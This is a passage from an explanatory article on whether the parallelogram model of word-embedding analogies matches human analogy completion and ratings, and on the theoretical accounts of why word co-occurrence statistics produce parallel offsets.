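| Synonyms and opposites | Very weak | Symmetry rules out a nonzero offset, and word meanings as a group score close to chance against shuffled pairs |

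## Does the parallelogram model describe how people make and judge analogies?

Rumelhart and Abrahamson meant the parallelogram as a model of human reasoning, but they tested it mostly on a small set of animals. Word embeddings let researchers test it on almost any analogy between common words. Peterson and colleagues did this in 2020 with word2vec and GloVe, using tasks in which people either completed analogies in their own words or rated completed analogies.

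### Completing analogies

Three groups of 61, 117 and 308 people answered questions of the form A:B::C:? with any word they liked. The questions came from earlier research and covered many relations that the Google set lacks, such as *wrench*:*toolbox* and *lateness*:*hurry*. In some questions both pairs came from the same topic (*answer*:*riddle*::*solution*:?), and in others they came from different topics (*answer*:*riddle*::*key*:?). Each question received about 30 responses. People often disagreed, and the most common answer made up an average of 55%, 53% and 47% of the responses in the three groups.

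A rule that returns a single word cannot reproduce this spread of answers. Peterson and colleagues therefore used each rule to rank the whole vocabulary, which was between two and three million words, and checked where people's answers came in the ranking. They compared three rules:

- **Parallelogram.** Rank words by their cosine with B − A + C.
- **Similarity to C.** Rank words by their cosine with C, ignoring A and B.
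- **Nearest neighbour.** Use Sadler and Shoben's rule, which looks near C or near B depending on which of the two is further from A.

Similarity to C predicted the full range of answers best. When it and the parallelogram ranked an answer differently, similarity to C gave the better rank 53.9% of the time with word2vec and 56.8% with GloVe. The nearest-neighbour rule did no better than the parallelogram with word2vec, but with GloVe it fell between the parallelogram and similarity to C. The parallelogram gave the most common answer to each question a slightly better median rank than similarity to C did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

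The margins are small, but the winning rule does not use the relation at all. It ranks words for *answer*:*riddle*::*key*:? exactly as it would for any other question whose third term is *key*. Peterson and colleagues pointed out that people who felt rushed or confused might have relied on similarity because it is easier to judge than a relation. They therefore turned to a task with direct questions about relations.

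### Rating relations

In the second experiment, 665 people (after exclusions) saw two word pairs at a time and rated how similar the relations in the two pairs were, from 1 to 7. The pairs came mainly from ten specific relations, with 30 pairs for each. The average rating was 5.01 when both pairs had the same specific relation, 4.02 when they had different relations of the same general type, and 2.70 when the general types differed.

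If the parallelogram model is right, these ratings should rise with the cosine between the two offsets. The fit varied sharply by relation and was best for people and their tools, such as *farmer*:*tractor*. The cosine did not predict the ratings at all for three relations: synonyms (*car*:*auto*), opposites (*old*:*young*) and things paired with a quality they lack (*harmony*:*discordant*). A measure based on the distance between the offsets, which also reflects their lengths, predicted the ratings somewhat better for the last two. It predicted them very well for places and their contents, such as *arsenal*:*weapon*.

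The failures on synonyms and opposites are unsurprising, since symmetric relations cannot have a consistent nonzero offset. Noisy ratings don't seem to explain why the model fits some relations better than others, because the fit did not depend on how consistently people rated each relation. Either these embeddings represent some relations poorly, or people compare different kinds of relation in different ways.

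### Reversing the order of the pairs

A better embedding might solve the first of these problems. Peterson and colleagues next looked for problems that would remain in any embedding with one fixed vector per word. One candidate was symmetry. The cosine and the distance between two offsets are the same whichever offset comes first, so neither measure can reproduce people's ratings if those ratings depend on the order of the pairs.

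About 1,000 participants saw one word pair, thought about its relation, then saw a second pair and rated how similar the two relations were. They rated 500 comparisons in both orders, with about 50 ratings for each order. The order made a significant difference at the 5% level in 75 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 25, so as many as a third of the 75 could be false positives. But 33 were also significant at the 1% level, when chance would produce about five.

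The largest difference was for *angry*:*smile* and *exhausted*:*run*, which received an average rating of 4.76 when *angry*:*smile* came first and 2.36 when it came second. Peterson and colleagues propose that people who start with *angry*:*smile* think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and an exhausted person doesn't want to run either. Those who start with *exhausted*:*run* may think that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make them angry. The first pair seems to determine which relation people look for in the second.

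Most comparisons showed no clear effect of order, and most of the significant differences were only about one point. A symmetric measure is therefore often a reasonable approximation, but it leaves out a systematic effect of order.

### Why a mother is like both a nurse and a frog

Distances also obey the triangle inequality: the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. For relations, this means that if one pair is very similar to a second, and the second is very similar to a third, then the first and third cannot be very different. Peterson and colleagues made twelve sets of three word pairs that they expected to break this rule, and 60 people (after exclusions) rated the resulting analogies. One set gave these results:

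| Analogy | Average rating (1–7) | Rescaled to 0–1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse*:*patient*::*mother*:*baby* | 5.55 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| *mother*:*baby*::*frog*:*tadpole* | 6.35 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| *nurse*:*patient*::*frog*:*tadpole* | 2.45 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

Each distance is minus the logarithm of the rescaled rating, based on a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard in which similarity falls exponentially with distance. The direct route is more than three times as long as the route through *mother*:*baby*, which has a length of 0.39.

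An exact parallelogram rules out this pattern even more simply. If patient − nurse equals baby − mother, and baby − mother equals tadpole − frog, then patient − nurse must equal tadpole − frog, so the third analogy would have to be as good as the first two.

People reject it because *mother*:*baby* has two relations. A mother looks after her baby, as a nurse looks after a patient, and she is also its parent, as a frog is the parent of a tadpole. A fixed offset has to represent both relations at once. Suppose offsets have one coordinate for care and one for parenthood:

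- *nurse*:*patient* = (1, 0)
- *mother*:*baby* = (1, 1)
- *frog*:*tadpole* = (0, 1)

The offset for *mother*:*baby* has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two. No fixed offset could be parallel to both, because they are at right angles to each other. But if the offset could change with context, it could be (1, 0) next to *nurse*:*patient* and (0, 1) next to *frog*:*tadpole*. The three cosines would then be 1, 1 and 0, much closer to people's judgments. Peterson and colleagues accept that a parallelogram model with context-specific word vectors might work for this reason. Such a model might also explain the effects of order, if the first pair influences how people interpret the second.

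Nine of the twelve sets broke the triangle inequality by a statistically clear margin. This doesn't show how common such cases are, because Peterson and colleagues designed the sets to produce them. The count also depends on how we convert ratings to distances. If we treat the rescaled ratings as cosines and convert them to angles, only four of the twelve sets break the inequality. The *nurse* example still does, with 76 degrees for the direct route and 68 for the indirect one. The explanation in terms of two relations doesn't depend on which conversion we use.

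The triangle inequality is also a weak constraint on real embeddings because their offsets are far from parallel, typically about 73 degrees apart even for inflections in word2vec. Two angles of that size could add up to about 145 degrees, so the third analogy could score much worse than the first two. People's average ratings for the three kinds of analogy were 5.44, 5.43 and 2.99. Still, in the preliminary report on these experiments, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds in either word2vec or GloVe.

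### Learning relations from examples

Another approach is to represent relations separately from the words they connect. Lu, Wu and Holyoak (2019), in *Emergence of analogy from relation learning*, described a model of this kind called BART, short for Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations. It starts from ordinary word2vec vectors but learns each of 79 relations from 20 labelled examples and about 70 counterexamples. Training has three stages:

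1. **Sort the differences.** BART subtracts one word's vector from the other's and puts the coordinates in order of the difference. It keeps both the original and the sorted versions.
2. **Select coordinates.** A regression picks out the coordinates that best separate examples of the relation from counterexamples, 127 of them on average.
3. **Learn weights.** BART estimates how much each selected coordinate should count, and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then calculate the probability that a new word pair has the relation.

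The sorting helps when pairs with the same relation have offsets that point in different directions. *Love* and *hate* differ in emotion, while *rich* and *poor* differ in wealth, so the two pairs' offsets may be large in different coordinates. If the offsets were (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), they would be at right angles even though both pairs are opposites. Sorting the coordinates from largest to smallest turns both offsets into (3, 0, 0).

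After training, BART represents any word pair as a list of 79 probabilities, one for each relation. It compares two pairs by the cosine between their lists. A pair can score highly on several relations, so *friend*:*enemy* can count as a contrast and, to some extent, a similarity.

The fairest comparison with raw offsets is a test of 80 two-choice analogies. For *insect*:*bee*::*fish*:?, the choices were *halibut* and *water*. BART got 84% right, the same as the average of 57 people, and word2vec offsets got 69%. Only 6% of the word pairs had appeared in the collection that supplied BART's training examples. BART did worse than people on opposites, despite the sorting step.

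Other comparisons probably exaggerate BART's advantage. Lu and colleagues also had it rank word pairs by how typical they were of a relation. BART's rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with people's, compared with 0.34 for offsets. But each relation had only 35 to 48 pairs, including the 20 that BART had trained on, which were the best examples. If those were the 20 most typical pairs, a program that only distinguished them from the rest would score about 0.86.

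The ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected present a similar problem. In *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity*, Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.46 between these ratings and BART's predictions. Offsets calculated from the context-dependent vectors of three early transformer language models had lower correlations, at 0.34 for the best layer of GPT-2, 0.27 for that of BERT and 0.22 for that of RoBERTa. Word2vec scored lower than all three. However, the rated pairs came from the same collection as BART's training examples, so BART had probably trained on about half of them.

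In Ichien, Lu and Holyoak (2022), *Predicting Patterns of Similarity Among Abstract Semantic Relations*, two groups of about 95 people arranged word pairs on a screen, placing pairs with similar relations close together. BART predicted the arrangements better than offsets did, both for the groups and for individuals. Here too, the pairs were among the most typical in the collection. People who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning separated different types of relation more sharply, so a single model may not fit everyone equally well.

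BART doesn't solve the problem of *nurse*, *mother* and *frog* by itself, because it gives a pair the same list of probabilities whatever the pair is compared with, and it compares these lists with a symmetric measure. But it can store several relations for one pair as separate numbers, so a further mechanism could select the relevant one.

The transformer results don't test context-specific offsets either, even though the vectors depend on context. Snefjella and colleagues put each pair in its own sentence, "A is related to B", so *mother*:*baby* would have the same offset whether it was compared with *nurse*:*patient* or *frog*:*tadpole*.

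### Are people bad at producing analogies?

Another possible explanation for the results of the completion experiments is that people know a good analogy when they see one but often fail to think of it. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, tested this by giving 846 of Peterson and colleagues' problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered every problem 40 times. The researchers then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 analogies completed by people and models, and excluded the 13% of raters who failed attention checks.

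Answers from five of the six models received higher average ratings than people's answers, but by no more than 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. For *enigma*:*puzzlement*::*explosion*:?, the models' answer, *shock*, scored 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, scored 5.62. The human average was lower mainly because of people's less common answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers to each problem, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse.

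They also repeated the ranking test with GloVe. This table shows how many responses came in the top 0.1% of each ranking, which is about 2,200 words:

| Rule | Human answers | Language model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78% | 86% |
| Similarity to C | 84% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80% | 85% |

Similarity to C was again the best predictor of the answers people gave, and also of the models' answers. However, the parallelogram ranked more of the human answers near the top, up to a cutoff of about 33rd place, after which similarity to C included more. The parallelogram's overall average rank was worse partly because it ranked a few human answers extremely low, with 1% of human answers accounting for half of that average.

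The parallelogram model's first choice matched only 4.8% of human responses, though this figure may be low partly because the model ranked the full vocabulary, apparently including A, B and C. Peterson and colleagues had written that GloVe's first answer captured around 80% of responses, but that figure is much closer to the share of responses in the top 0.1% of the ranking than to the share ranked first.

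### Predicting which answers people prefer

The results were different for ratings. For each problem, Liu and colleagues took the gap in average rating between a model's answers and people's answers. They then tested what predicted it:

| Difference between model and human answers | Effect on the rating gap |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the two offsets | +0.21 |
| Similarity to C | −0.10 |
| Word frequency | −0.19 |

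These are standardised coefficients, so a one-standard-deviation increase in the first measure was associated with a rating gap about 0.2 standard deviations larger. Answers with more parallel offsets therefore tended to get better ratings, while closer similarity to C didn't help. Rarer words also tended to get better ratings. The pattern was much the same for the most frequent answers alone, even though the models no longer had an advantage.

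The models' vectors predicted ratings less well than GloVe vectors did. Liu and colleagues took vectors from each of the four open models' residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text to which every layer adds its output. The coefficients for offsets between these vectors were between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. Vectors taken from the full sentence "king is to queen as man is to woman" predicted ratings less well than vectors for isolated words.

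This tests context-specific offsets more directly than Snefjella and colleagues did, because the full sentence contains both pairs. The result is discouraging but not decisive, since a few units with very large values can dominate the cosines between a transformer's vectors. Snefjella and colleagues standardised each unit for that reason.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, even if neither people nor language models produce analogies that way. The ratings support this only weakly. Their correlation with the closeness of D to B − A + C was 0.16, so closeness accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ratings.

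They then adjusted GloVe by training it on 123,454 analogies to make the parallelograms more exact. This raised the correlation to 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and roughly doubled the share of human answers that the parallelogram ranked first, to 9.8%. Liu and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that people's judgements follow the geometry of relations. But the training analogies combined word pairs that shared a relation, so the adjusted embedding, like BART, had information about relations that ordinary GloVe lacks.

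The difference between producing and judging analogies may also be smaller than it looks. Raters saw only answers that people or models had already produced, and most of those were close to C. Similarity to C may therefore have mattered less in the ratings because it had already ruled out most of the vocabulary. Both results would fit an account in which similarity brings a set of words to mind and the relation helps people choose between them. Neither set of experiments tested those steps directly.

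A more serious difficulty is that much of the earlier evidence against the parallelogram model came from people's judgements of analogies. Their limited ability to think of good answers can't explain why reversing two complete pairs changes their ratings, or why they don't judge *nurse*:*patient* to match *frog*:*tadpole*.

Liu and colleagues' data include a similar case. For *diary*:*person*::*biography*:?, people answered *author* and the models answered *subject*. Both answers make sense, because a diary is written by a person and is also about that person. Raters preferred *author*, but the offset from *diary* to *person* is the same under either interpretation, so it does not indicate which one a rater has in mind.

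## Why would word co-occurrence produce parallel offsets?

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words occur near each other, so any parallel offsets must come from a regularity in those co-occurrence counts or from how training uses them. Several researchers have tried to prove where the parallels come from. The proof is short for an ideal embedding, whose dot products reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly. Most of the disagreement is about real embeddings, which have only a few hundred numbers per word and reproduce the statistics approximately.

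### Equal ratios give equal offsets

GloVe's offsets are meant to encode ratios of probabilities. For *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* to form a parallelogram, both pairs need the same ratio for each context word x:

P(x | woman) / P(x | man) = P(x | queen) / P(x | king) for every x.

These invented probabilities meet it:

| Context word x | P(x given man) | P(x given woman) | P(x given king) | P(x given queen) | Both ratios |
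|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| she | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5 |
| throne | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |

Since P(i, x) = P(i) P(x | i), the PMI of a word i and a context word x equals log [P(x | i) / P(x)]. Subtracting the value for *man* from the value for *woman* cancels P(x):

PMI(woman, x) − PMI(man, x) = log [P(x | woman) / P(x | man)].

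The same holds for *queen* and *king*, and by assumption the two ratios are equal. The rows of the PMI table therefore satisfy

PMI(woman) − PMI(man) = PMI(queen) − PMI(king),

which is an exact parallelogram. In the example, both offsets are (−2.32, 2.32, 0) in base-2 logarithms. Every step also works backwards, so a parallelogram between PMI rows implies equal ratios.

The derivation is short because the condition already assumes most of the result. Real text can meet that condition only roughly. *Queen*, for example, occurs near *bee* for reasons unrelated to the difference between men and women.

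### Skip-gram as a factorisation of PMI

A PMI row has one number for every word in the vocabulary, whereas skip-gram learns a few hundred numbers for each word by distinguishing real neighbours from random words. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed how the two are related.

Take a word i and a context word j, and let s be the dot product of their vectors, uⱼ · vᵢ. In a text with N pairs of neighbours, i and j occur together N P(i, j) times. If the software draws k random words for each real pair, in proportion to their frequency, it will draw j as a random partner for i about k N P(i) P(j) times. The part of the training objective that depends on s is then

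N P(i, j) log σ(s) + k N P(i) P(j) log σ(−s).

This is highest where its derivative is zero, which happens when eˢ = P(i, j) / [k P(i) P(j)]. Taking logarithms gives

uⱼ · vᵢ = PMI(i, j) − log k.

In the small Wikipedia table from the first section, *cherry* and *pie* occur together 442 times, compared with about 21 expected by chance. With k = 5, the software would pair them at random about 106 times. The best dot product is log (442/106) ≈ 1.43, which is their PMI of 3.04 (in natural logarithms) minus log 5.

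If every dot product has its best value, multiplying the word vectors by the context vectors gives the whole table of PMI minus log k. In this sense, skip-gram implicitly factorises the table. This mainly requires that training can set each dot product without affecting the others, as *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) points out in its own derivation. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), the original proof requires at least as many dimensions as there are words, though later work relaxed this. Word pairs that never occur together are a further problem because their PMI is minus infinity.

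Two other differences between the theorem and word2vec do not affect offsets. The term log k is the same throughout the table, so it cancels when one row is subtracted from another. Word2vec also draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, rather than their plain frequency. This replaces P(j) in the formula with another number that depends only on the context word, so it cancels too.

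Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, used this result to prove the ratio argument for skip-gram. If the factorisation is exact and the ratios are equal, then for every context word x

uₓ · [(woman − man) − (queen − king)] = 0.

The vector in square brackets is at right angles to every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property, so the two offsets are identical.

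### Real embeddings are not exact

In practice, embeddings have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. With 300 dimensions, the dot products can't all be set independently, so training has to fit some word pairs less closely in order to fit others better. *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) describes the result as a weighted factorisation, in which frequent pairs count for more.

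Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured how far a trained embedding is from the ideal. They trained skip-gram on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with 500 dimensions and settings chosen to match the theorem as closely as possible. They calculated what each word's vector would be if it were a linear function of the word's PMI row. The correlation between the calculated and actual vectors averaged 0.643 for the ten thousand most common words. The correlation for *king* was 0.825, one of the highest.

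A closer fit to the PMI table doesn't necessarily give better analogies. Levy and Goldberg also factorised PMI tables directly with singular value decomposition. The resulting vectors were at least as good as skip-gram's at judging word similarity, but skip-gram was better at analogies, which Levy and Goldberg suspected was due to its weighting. In their other 2014 paper, skip-gram also beat full rows of positive PMI under 3CosAdd, even though the ratio argument applies more directly to the full rows. That comparison is imperfect, because positive PMI replaces negative values with zero, which also breaks the argument. A good explanation would have to account for why parallel offsets survive compression, and perhaps why compression helps.

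### Text as a random walk

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) made this their main question in *RAND-WALK*. They noted that the right answer to an analogy usually beats the next best by a small margin. When they fitted vectors to PMI, the dot products were off by a weighted average of 17%, and comparing two offsets involves six dot products, so the errors could easily have been large enough to ruin the analogies.

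"A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings" (Arora et al., 2016) starts its explanation with a model of how text is generated. A "discourse vector" c represents the current topic and drifts slowly and randomly over the surface of a sphere. At each step, the model produces word i, whose vector is vᵢ, with probability exp(c · vᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(c · v) over the whole vocabulary. The crucial assumption is that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning they have no preferred direction, which makes Z nearly the same for almost every topic.

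Nearby words come from almost the same c, so the probability of i and j together is the average of exp(c · (vᵢ + vⱼ)) / Z² over all topics. In d dimensions, c · (vᵢ + vⱼ) has roughly a normal distribution with variance |vᵢ + vⱼ|² / d, and the average of its exponential has a simple formula. The results are

log P(i, j) ≈ |vᵢ + vⱼ|² / 2d − 2 log Z
log P(i) ≈ |vᵢ|² / 2d − log Z.

Subtracting log P(i) and log P(j) from the first line leaves

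PMI(i, j) ≈ vᵢ · vⱼ / d.

This resembles Levy and Goldberg's result, but it holds for embeddings with few dimensions. It requires few dimensions because a set of vectors can be isotropic only if it contains many more vectors than dimensions.

Arora and colleagues then assumed that all the pairs in a relation share the same probability ratios, apart from noise. Each context word x gives an equation for the offset:

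vₓ · (B − A) / d = (shared value for x) + (noise).

The vocabulary had 68,430 words, so there are 68,430 equations for a few hundred unknown coordinates. Finding the offset is like fitting a line through many scattered points, where random errors mostly cancel. According to the theorem, the relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words. With 300 dimensions, that would make it about 15 times smaller. This would explain why compressed vectors do better than full PMI rows.

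Several researchers have objected to the assumption of isotropy. Mimno and Thompson (2017) found in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* that skip-gram's word vectors occupy a narrow cone pointing away from the context vectors. Korchinski and colleagues point out that perfect isotropy would give the PMI table d equal eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the table varies along each of its main directions. In Wikipedia, the eigenvalues span a wide range.

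Arora and colleagues had anticipated some of this, showing that weaker conditions are enough and checking them on embeddings trained on Wikipedia. For 1,000 random directions, Z mostly stayed within 10% of its average. The noise theorem requires only that the vectors' spread not be too small in any direction. The quadratic mean of the singular values, which measures average spread, was 34.3, and the smallest singular value was 11. Eigenvalues of the PMI table correspond to the squares of these values, so even in these embeddings the average eigenvalue was about ten times the smallest. The broad spectrum therefore counts against the idealised model but not necessarily against the noise theorem. The cone is more of a problem for skip-gram, since Arora and colleagues name GloVe and CBOW, but not skip-gram, as the other embeddings where Z was steadiest.

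The noise also has to be random with respect to the word vectors, and I would expect much of it not to be.

*Queen* and *bee* share a topic, and departures from the shared ratios that extend across a topic will not cancel out. Even for inflections in word2vec, the average cosine between offsets is only about 0.3, which suggests that a lot of noise remains. If each offset were a shared part plus an unrelated part of its own, the unrelated part would be about 1.5 times as long as the shared one.

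### Adding words together

Another line of work starts from adding word vectors. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, used the idea of a paraphrase, a single word that has the same neighbours as a set of words occurring together. *King* might paraphrase *man* and *royal*. If a paraphrase's vector is the sum of the vectors in the set, then king = man + royal and queen = woman + royal. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives king − queen = man − woman, which is the parallelogram.

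Bayes' rule shows when vectors should add in this way. If *man* and *royal* occur independently of each other near any given word x, then

P(x | man, royal) ∝ P(x | man) P(x | royal) / P(x).

Skip-gram represents each probability on the right as the exponential of a dot product, so multiplying the probabilities adds the dot products. Dividing by P(x) disrupts this sum unless P(x) is the same for every word, so Gittens and colleagues assumed that all words are equally common.

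Real word frequencies don't fit this assumption. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common word is about a thousandth as frequent as the most common one. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that Gittens and colleagues themselves called the assumption unrealistic. But it isn't needed if the vectors represent PMI. Dividing both sides of the equation by P(x) turns each probability into its ratio to the value expected by chance. The logarithms of those ratios are PMI values, which add up to a constant whatever the word frequencies are.

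Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, took this route, and also dropped the assumption of independence by writing out the errors it causes. For any two words a and b, Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives the basic step as

PMI({a, b}, x) = PMI(a, x) + PMI(b, x) + Δ(x).

The left side compares how often x occurs near both words with what chance predicts. Δ(x) is the dependence error, which is zero if a and b are independent both in general and near x. Applying this to *woman* and *king*, and then to *man* and *queen*, gives

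PMI(queen, x) = PMI(woman, x) − PMI(man, x) + PMI(king, x) + ρ(x) + [Δ(x) for *woman*, *king*] − [Δ(x) for *man*, *queen*].

Here ρ(x) = log [P(x | man, queen) / P(x | woman, king)] is the paraphrase error. It is small if the words that appear near *man* and *queen* together also appear near *woman* and *king* together.

This equation holds for any four words with nonzero probabilities, even if they make no analogy. It explains analogies only if ρ is small for them and the two dependence errors nearly cancel. Allen and Hospedales make the first condition true by definition. They define an analogy as a pair of word transformations with the same parameters, and show that this amounts to *man* and *queen* paraphrasing *woman* and *king*. The analogies people recognise may or may not meet that definition. Allen and Hospedales also assume that sums of PMI rows remain sums in word2vec's vectors.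 They note that this holds exactly for a least-squares factorisation, but treat the proof for word2vec as beyond the scope of their paper.

### Do the paraphrases exist?

Fournier and Dunbar tested the paraphrase explanation on BATS and found three problems. First, only 16% of the word pairs the explanation relies on, such as *king* and *woman*, ever co-occurred within a window of five words. They could not estimate the probabilities for the other 84%, yet the embedding trained on the same text performed about as well as expected on BATS.

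Second, where the errors could be calculated, the paraphrase error was smaller than the dependence errors but showed little connection with analogy success. The errors were similar across relations with very different analogy scores.

The third test was the most direct. If small paraphrase errors make analogies work, *man* and *queen* should be among the best paraphrases of *woman* and *king*. Fournier and Dunbar ranked the correct pair among all 100 million pairs of the ten thousand most common words. Its average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. The correct pair still ranked very low among only the pairs that contained one of the correct words.

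Allen and Hospedales had already restricted their theory to texts and windows large enough for every relevant combination to occur, but this text was small. Each estimate requires three words to occur within five words of each other, so many counts are zero. Fournier and Dunbar replaced the resulting infinite logarithms with ±34.5. For regular plurals, they list a paraphrase error of 177, which just 26 such replacements would produce. The error could therefore reflect missing data more than a real difference in meaning.

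That reply is a better defense of the equation than of the explanation. Skip-gram learns from pairs of words, and the ratio argument also needs only pairs, but the paraphrase account splits the same departure from equal ratios into parts that depend on combinations of three words, most of which are too rare to measure. Fournier and Dunbar's figures also suggest that paraphrasing isn't the main issue. For regular plurals, the dependence errors came to 1,006 out of a total of 1,032, so a perfect paraphrase would have left most of the error.

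### Equal distances

Ethayarajh and colleagues' main theorem describes parallelograms by the lengths of their sides. It uses a quantity they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(i, j) = PMI(i, j) + log P(i, j).

A revised version of their paper spells out the assumptions. The factorisation is exact, every word is equally likely to have itself as a neighbour (with probability r), and each context vector is the matching word vector multiplied by the same positive number λ. It follows that

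λ |vᵢ − vⱼ|² = 2 log r − csPMI(i, j).

Words with a high csPMI are therefore close together. Since opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length, A:B::C:D requires csPMI(A, B) = csPMI(C, D) and csPMI(A, C) = csPMI(B, D).

The theorem states that these conditions are also sufficient if the four points lie in one plane, but there are exceptions, such as A = (0, 0), B = (1, 1), C = (2, 1) and D = (3, 0). Sides AB and CD both have length √2, and sides AC and BD both have length √5. But the offsets from A to B and from C to D are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Equal csPMI can show that offsets have the same length, but not that they have the same direction.

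The assumption about context vectors is hard to reconcile with real embeddings. Mimno and Thompson found that skip-gram's word vectors point away from its context vectors. Allen and Hospedales, objecting to Arora and colleagues, add that no exact factorisation of a typical PMI table can use the same vectors for words and contexts. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that idealised conditions can explain a result without holding exactly, so the empirical test matters more.

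They trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and calculated how much csPMI varied between the pairs of each relation in the Google set. Five of the 14 relations show the pattern:

| Relation | Variance of csPMI | Median times a pair occurs together | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 0.345 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Plural nouns | 0.590 | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Past tenses | 1.022 | 444 | 65.1% |
| Opposites | 3.003 | 49 | 55.4% |
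| Currencies | 4.008 | 19 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 relations, variance and accuracy were negatively correlated, as the theory predicts, with a coefficient of −0.70. Excluding currencies weakens the correlation to −0.57. Accuracy also correlates at 0.75 with the logarithm of how often the pairs occur together, so a simpler explanation also fits the data. Rare pairs have unreliable csPMI values and poorly trained dot products, which could produce the correlation between variance and accuracy even if csPMI had no special role.

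Ethayarajh and colleagues accept part of this and use it to help explain why real embeddings work. They found that skip-gram's dot products were closer to PMI − log k for frequent pairs, and argued that analogies still work because they mostly involve such pairs. In a more direct check of the distance formula, negative csPMI and squared distance had a moderate correlation of 0.50 for random word pairs, whereas an exact formula would give 1.

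### Pulling neighbours together

These accounts all rely on PMI or something close to it. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, did without it. Their Contrastive Word Model pulls the vector of each word c towards those of its neighbours w and pushes it away from random words w′. For each such triple, training reduces

max(0, m − cos(c, w) + cos(c, w′)),

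which is zero once the neighbour is closer than the random word by a margin m. At the minimum, they argue, each vector points in the direction of

(average vector of the word's neighbours) − (average vector of all words).

Subtracting one word from another cancels the second average. The offset then depends only on differences between neighbour probabilities. Suppose that a single number ζ satisfies

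P(x | B) − P(x | A) = ζ [P(x | D) − P(x | C)] for every x.

When all vectors are rescaled to length 1, the offsets satisfy B − A = ζ (D − C). They are parallel for any positive ζ, but the four points form a parallelogram only if ζ = 1.

The proof makes two simplifying assumptions. It treats every triple as still active, although those that already meet the margin no longer contribute to the objective. It also assumes that a scaling factor is the same for every word, which was close to true in a sample of 5,000 words. Ri and colleagues show that skip-gram and GloVe also pull neighbours together and push other words apart, and conclude that any model of this kind should produce parallel offsets, although they proved this only for their own model.

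The trained embeddings give the wider claim some support. On BATS, the new model scored 0.677 for pairing consistency, compared with 0.675 for skip-gram and 0.667 for GloVe. It trained in about 35 minutes, while the other two took 29 hours or more. When the probability differences were nearly proportional and ζ was close to 1, the nearest word to B − A + C was correct in 65% of cases, against 27% for BATS as a whole. But only 984 of the tens of thousands of four-word sets possible in BATS had differences that close to proportional.

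Even an exact match in ratios doesn't guarantee parallel offsets in Ri and colleagues' model, so their condition is not equivalent to the ratio condition. In the invented table at the start of this section, the ratios match exactly, but *he* requires ζ = 1 and *she* requires ζ = 2. The similar scores suggest that real analogies come about as close to one condition as to the other, and that a shared direction doesn't require PMI.

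Both conditions still assume two pairs of words whose neighbours differ in matching ways, and none of these proofs explains why a language should contain such pairs. Korchinski and colleagues propose that a word is a bundle of attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The ratios would then match automatically.

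## What do the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix explain?

Korchinski and colleagues used their model of independent attributes to calculate what happens to parallelograms when an embedding keeps only part of the co-occurrence information. They worked with the ratio matrix

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)),

whose logarithm is PMI. They wanted to explain four observations:

- The leading eigenvectors of M, which are the patterns that account for most of the table, already separate words by meaning.
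- Analogies become more accurate as an embedding includes more of these eigenvectors, and then level off.
- They are more accurate when the embedding approximates log M instead of M.
- They survive when researchers remove the word pairs that make up the analogy from the text.

### Four words and two attributes

In this model, a word is a list of attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, and every possible list is a word. For each attribute, two words' chance of occurring together is multiplied by 1 + s if their values match and by 1 − s if they differ, where the strength s is between 0 and 1. The attributes act independently, meaning that their factors multiply. This is the symmetric version of the model, in which both values of an attribute are equally common.

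Suppose there are only two attributes, royalty and femaleness, each with a strength of 0.5. *Man* is (−1, −1), *woman* is (−1, 1), *king* is (1, −1) and *queen* is (1, 1). For a word with attributes a₁ and a₂ and a word with attributes b₁ and b₂,

M = (1 + 0.5a₁b₁)(1 + 0.5a₂b₂) = 1 + 0.5a₁b₁ + 0.5a₂b₂ + 0.25a₁a₂b₁b₂.

This gives the following table:

| M | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
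| man | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| woman | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| king | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
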